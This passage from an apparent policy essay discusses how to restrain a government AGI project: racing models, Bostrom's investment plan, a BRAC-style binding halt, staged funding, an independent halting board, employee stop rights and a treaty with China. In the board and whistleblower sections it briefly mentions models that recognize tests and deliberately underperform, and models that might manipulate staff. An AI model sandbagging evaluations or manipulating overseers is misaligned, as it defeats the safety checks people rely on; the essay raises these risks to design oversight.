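There may also be cheaper ways to reduce racing among companies. Forethought believed regulation could do much of this, and noted that competitors also examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed that a government project bring the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.

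### Competition and money in the Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the effect of competition mathematically. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the developer down. The winner gets a large prize, but a catastrophe harms every developer, whoever caused it.

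Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts more of the total towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives. Each developer expects to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of developers is below a critical level, but they keep racing above that level even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

Invented figures help explain why anyone would do that. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, each developer would lose 400 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected value is then 70 minus 120, or −50. But a developer that stays out still expects to lose 120, because the others will continue. If joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and raises the risk to 32 percent, it expects to gain 17 and lose 128, for a total of −111. That is better than −120,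 so it joins, even though every developer would be better off if they all stopped.

Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the number of developers. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make the outcome safer when there are few developers, because they can afford more safety work. Above the critical number, extra money raises the risk. A soft budget might therefore be fairly harmless in a race between two projects but dangerous in a race among ten.

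Merging the American companies would reduce the number of developers, which counts in favor of a single project. But nobody knows what the critical number is, and China might respond by concentrating its own resources. The model also describes firms, and two governments might care more about beating each other than two companies do. A larger prize for winning would draw resources towards speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project could improve matters, and that one developer's commitment to safety could lead its competitors to slow down too. A public project whose mission is to win is nearly the opposite of the one they describe. Competitors must also believe the commitment, and a government that usually rescues its projects and relaxes its milestones might have trouble convincing them that it would wait.

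### Allied and corporate alternatives

Belfield proposed that the United States build frontier AI together with allied governments and private companies. He ranked this above both a national project and a private one for safety, but last for feasibility. Washington would probably make the final decisions, but its partners could complain, or withdraw their money, chips and electricity. The project would start with a pilot and expand only if the pilot succeeded.

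The partners' right to leave would work somewhat like the second bank's right, in the earlier model, to refuse to complete the first bank's project. This restraint would be weak if the partners depended on American military protection, and Belfield doubted that East Asian governments could do without that protection. His main precedent, the F-35 fighter, has many foreign partners but also notorious overruns.

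In a more speculative note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought considered the possibility that the first AGI project would become so powerful that it governed the world in practice. That would be a reason to prefer a project led by several democratic governments, under an interim agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. An expiry date is attractive because the project would need a new decision to continue. But if the project had become that powerful, its members might find it easy to ignore the date.

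In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed leaving AGI development to companies that would sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments, which might then feel less need to race. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, but it could still block unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models until the companies met its standards.

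Bostrom's plan has an important advantage over a government program: it would separate the official who judges the work from the manager who runs it. It would also create many opponents of a halt. Bostrom wants powerful people everywhere to own shares so that they will defend the companies against expropriation, but the same people would lose money in a long pause. He would also spread data centers across several countries to make seizure harder, which would probably make a shutdown harder too. Because ordinary regulation may be too slow for AI, he suggests placing officials inside the companies, where they could gradually adopt the managers' views.

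### How Congress tied its own hands on military bases

Politicians can sometimes agree in advance to accept a decision that they would later vote against. The US Congress did this with military bases. In 1977 Congress had made closures very difficult by requiring long studies that opponents could challenge in court. The country had more bases than it needed, but each had representatives who would fight to keep it open.

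The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) describes how Congress found a way around its own resistance to closing military bases in 1988. The defense secretary proposed a list of closures using uniform criteria, and GAO reviewed the data. An independent commission held hearings and revised the list, which the president could accept or reject only as a whole. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject the entire list. If Congress didn't, the Defense Department had to start the closures within two years and finish within about six.

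The all-or-nothing rule prevented members from trading votes to save individual bases. The deadline was at least as important, because the bases would now close if Congress did nothing. To stop a list, opponents needed a majority in both houses and the signature of a president who had just approved the list, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A member could campaign loudly for a local base and still let it close. The commission also exercised its own judgment, and in 2005 it rejected several closures that the Air Force wanted, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure* (2014).

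Congress authorized rounds of base closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and all five lists took effect. The first four commissions recommended closing 97 major bases. Including smaller sites, the Defense Department had 451 installations to close or reorganize, and it finished on schedule by 2001, according to *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood 2002). Each round cut the department's infrastructure by about 5 percent on average, measured by replacement cost.

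By 2020 the closures had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated, partly because of environmental cleanup. The department claims the closures save $12 billion a year, but GAO doubted in 2022 that the figure was still valid, and the department lacked complete records to support it. Officials could also hide a weak case for one closure by combining it with stronger ones in a single recommendation. GAO advised them to combine closures less often and to itemize the costs and savings when they did.

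The arrangement bound Congress for only one round at a time. The Pentagon asked for another round in each budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. In one case, the House voted 248 to 175 to keep a ban on even considering a new round, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Members had some respectable reasons. The savings from 2005 had disappointed them, GAO had found the Pentagon's estimate of surplus space unreliable, and some thought the country might need the bases against Russia and China. Closing bases was easiest when the foreign threat seemed weakest, since the first four rounds took place while the armed forces were shrinking after the Cold War.

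Congress could apply the same method to an AGI program by making an expert board's halt binding unless both houses voted to lift it within 45 days. It would have to pass the law before anyone knew which training run the board might stop. The method would be weaker here because a list of closures spreads the losses over many districts, whereas a halt would put a single program entirely at risk. A future Congress could also repeal the law, but repeal takes time and happens in public, which gives some protection against a hasty decision.

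### Termination by default and money in stages

Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a weapons program with a large cost overrun needs only the defense secretary's certification to continue. A stronger rule for an AGI program would end its funding after a large overrun unless Congress voted to continue it. Legislators would then be responsible for continuing the program, instead of leaving the decision to an official who had probably supported it from the start.

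Managers could avoid the rule by resetting the program's targets, or by classifying the program so heavily that the law did not apply, since the most secret weapons programs are exempt from Nunn-McCurdy. They might also hide bad news, as the Navy and its contractors did with the A-12 bomber. If only cost triggered the rule, managers could cut safety tests to stay under the limit. Failure to meet a stated safety condition would be a better trigger, and Congress could exclude the cost of repairs from any spending limit.

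A program's models would still exist after it ended, and somebody would have to guard them. Dismissed researchers might also take their knowledge to a less careful laboratory. A termination law should therefore fund a small staff to keep the models secure.

Congress could also fund the program one stage at a time. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed checkpoints before a model's main training, after it, before staff began to use the model internally, and before it gained access to more systems or data. Withholding money works best before the first checkpoint. Belfield estimated that a cluster of AI computers typically costs about ten times as much as a single frontier training run on it. Once the government has paid for the cluster, the next training run is cheap by comparison, and letting staff use the finished model costs even less. The most dangerous steps may need so little new money that a budget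 vote could not stop them.

An agency could evade staged funding by signing contracts with large cancellation fees, or by moving money from a vaguely named account, as the War Department did for the atomic bomb. Frequent votes would also put pressure on safety work, as Starliner's repeatedly postponed launch dates did.

### An outside board with the power to halt

Civilians would lead the expert board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. The board could forbid developers from training a new model at a higher level of computing power or using a finished one internally. Letting them continue would require more than a simple majority. If five members voted under a two-thirds rule, any two could block the work.

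She modeled the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue binding rules, so it is the better model for a board's powers. Officials can overrule advice, as NASA's administrator did in 2006 when the agency's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against a launch.

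A president could weaken the board by nominating enthusiasts, dismissing critics if the law allowed it, or leaving seats empty. The law should make any approval invalid without a quorum, so that vacancies stop the work instead of letting it proceed without review. Developers could also split a large training run into smaller ones that fall below the threshold. The tests might also fail, since there is evidence that some models can recognize a test and deliberately perform badly.

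The board would also lack a clear standard. Nuclear regulators can require that a reactor design keep the expected frequency of a major core meltdown below one in 10,000 years, because engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves. Hastings-Woodhouse accepted that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concluded that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. An honest board might therefore say no at its first serious review, and its political sponsors would then have to decide whether to uphold the rules they had written.

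The few people given this power might stop useful work for too long, or use their control of the program to influence how the government used AI. She would limit them to technical safety and leave strategy to elected officials, though she admitted that fear of a rival could affect even a technical judgment. A board could also make developers less careful if they came to see safety as the board's responsibility.

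### A second project and a reserve for delay

NASA could refuse to bring two astronauts home on Starliner because it had another spacecraft. Congress could give itself a similar choice by paying for a second AI project, although two laboratories using similar methods might discover the same fault at the same time.

The greater risk is that the two projects would race. Officials could reduce it by giving the second project different work, such as maintaining an older model that had passed its tests and examining the newer one for faults. Its managers would be paid to find problems and would gain nothing by finishing first. They would probably ask for a larger role eventually, and an administration that wanted faster progress would be tempted to agree. Congress might also merge the two projects to save money.

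Forethought suggested dividing the work differently. A central project would do only the initial training and the safety tests, and private companies would then adapt models close to the most advanced ones and sell access to them. This would preserve more expertise outside the project and give customers something to use during a halt. But those customers would also complain about a long halt.

Setting aside money for a delay would cost less than funding a second project. Suppose a six-month halt would cost $4 billion in salaries, electricity and repairs. If Congress had to vote for that money during the halt, the program's supporters could argue that Congress was paying people to do nothing. With the money already appropriated, nobody would need to restart the work just to justify the payroll.

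Managers might call an ordinary delay a safety pause to get money from the reserve, which would make the reserve another soft budget. The outside board should therefore control the money. It would also need to check how researchers spent the pause, because in the Chicago model extra resources always bring AGI sooner. A reserve makes waiting affordable for the program's staff, but a rival could still catch up in the meantime, so it would help most with faults that engineers could repair in a few months.

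### Protecting people who object

The engineers who first notice a danger may be too junior to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any technical employee halt a training run through a single duty officer. That officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to explain the halt to internal reviewers within an hour, and the board would decide on any long halt. Toyota's production workers can similarly stop the line when they see a fault.

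For slower disputes, she recommended a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical objection. The employee could stay anonymous by using a representative and could appeal. Congress would also have to change the law, because whistleblower protection for contractors covers "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove for an unprecedented AI system. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

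Managers can punish dissenters without formally breaking rules against retaliation, by giving them dull assignments or excluding them from meetings. Secrecy makes this easier because dissenters cannot take their complaints outside the program, as Joseph Rotblat found when he left Los Alamos. Confidential access to the board and a few members of Congress would help, if some of them had enough technical staff to understand the complaints.

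The main risk of letting employees halt a run is sabotage. A foreign agent, or an employee who opposed the program, could stop an expensive run by inventing a danger. Requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond an hour would limit the damage, but it would also return the decision to people with a reason to continue. The power to pause a run for an hour is still much better than none. Thiokol's engineers could not stop the Challenger launch themselves once their managers had changed their minds.

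### A deal with rivals

An agreement with China would address the main reason for refusing to stop, because each country would lose less by pausing if the other paused too. The president would have to negotiate the deal, and both governments would have to keep it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended preparing for this before a crisis. If her board judged that the work could not continue safely for some time, the United States would tell China that it had paused, share evidence of the danger if possible, and begin talks on a treaty.

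*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 view that a safety treaty was "fanciful", and disputes the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the race is dangerous enough, each side may prefer to stop as long as the other does. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each country, racing while the other pauses is worth 2, racing each other is worth 0, and pausing alone is worth −4. A country should then pause if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. If racing against a paused rival were worth 4 instead of 2, a country would do better to race however sure it was that the other would pause.

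Inspection could supply some of that confidence, but it is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but training a forbidden model leaves no physical trace in a data center. Engineers could build controls into AI chips that limit how many chips can work together or require a license for them to run. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, concluded that this was possible but might take several years, while the designers of one such system thought they could produce convincing prototypes in about 18 months.

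A government could cheat with a hidden data center, or with better algorithms that needed fewer chips. It might also use a pause to catch up. The other side could learn how to build a dangerous model from the evidence that it is dangerous. If an agreement failed after one country had slowed down, that country could be more reluctant to pause again.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggested placing verification research in a national laboratory outside the AGI project, where staff could work with foreigners under lighter security rules. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way in 1988, when they jointly tested methods for measuring underground nuclear explosions while both were still building weapons.
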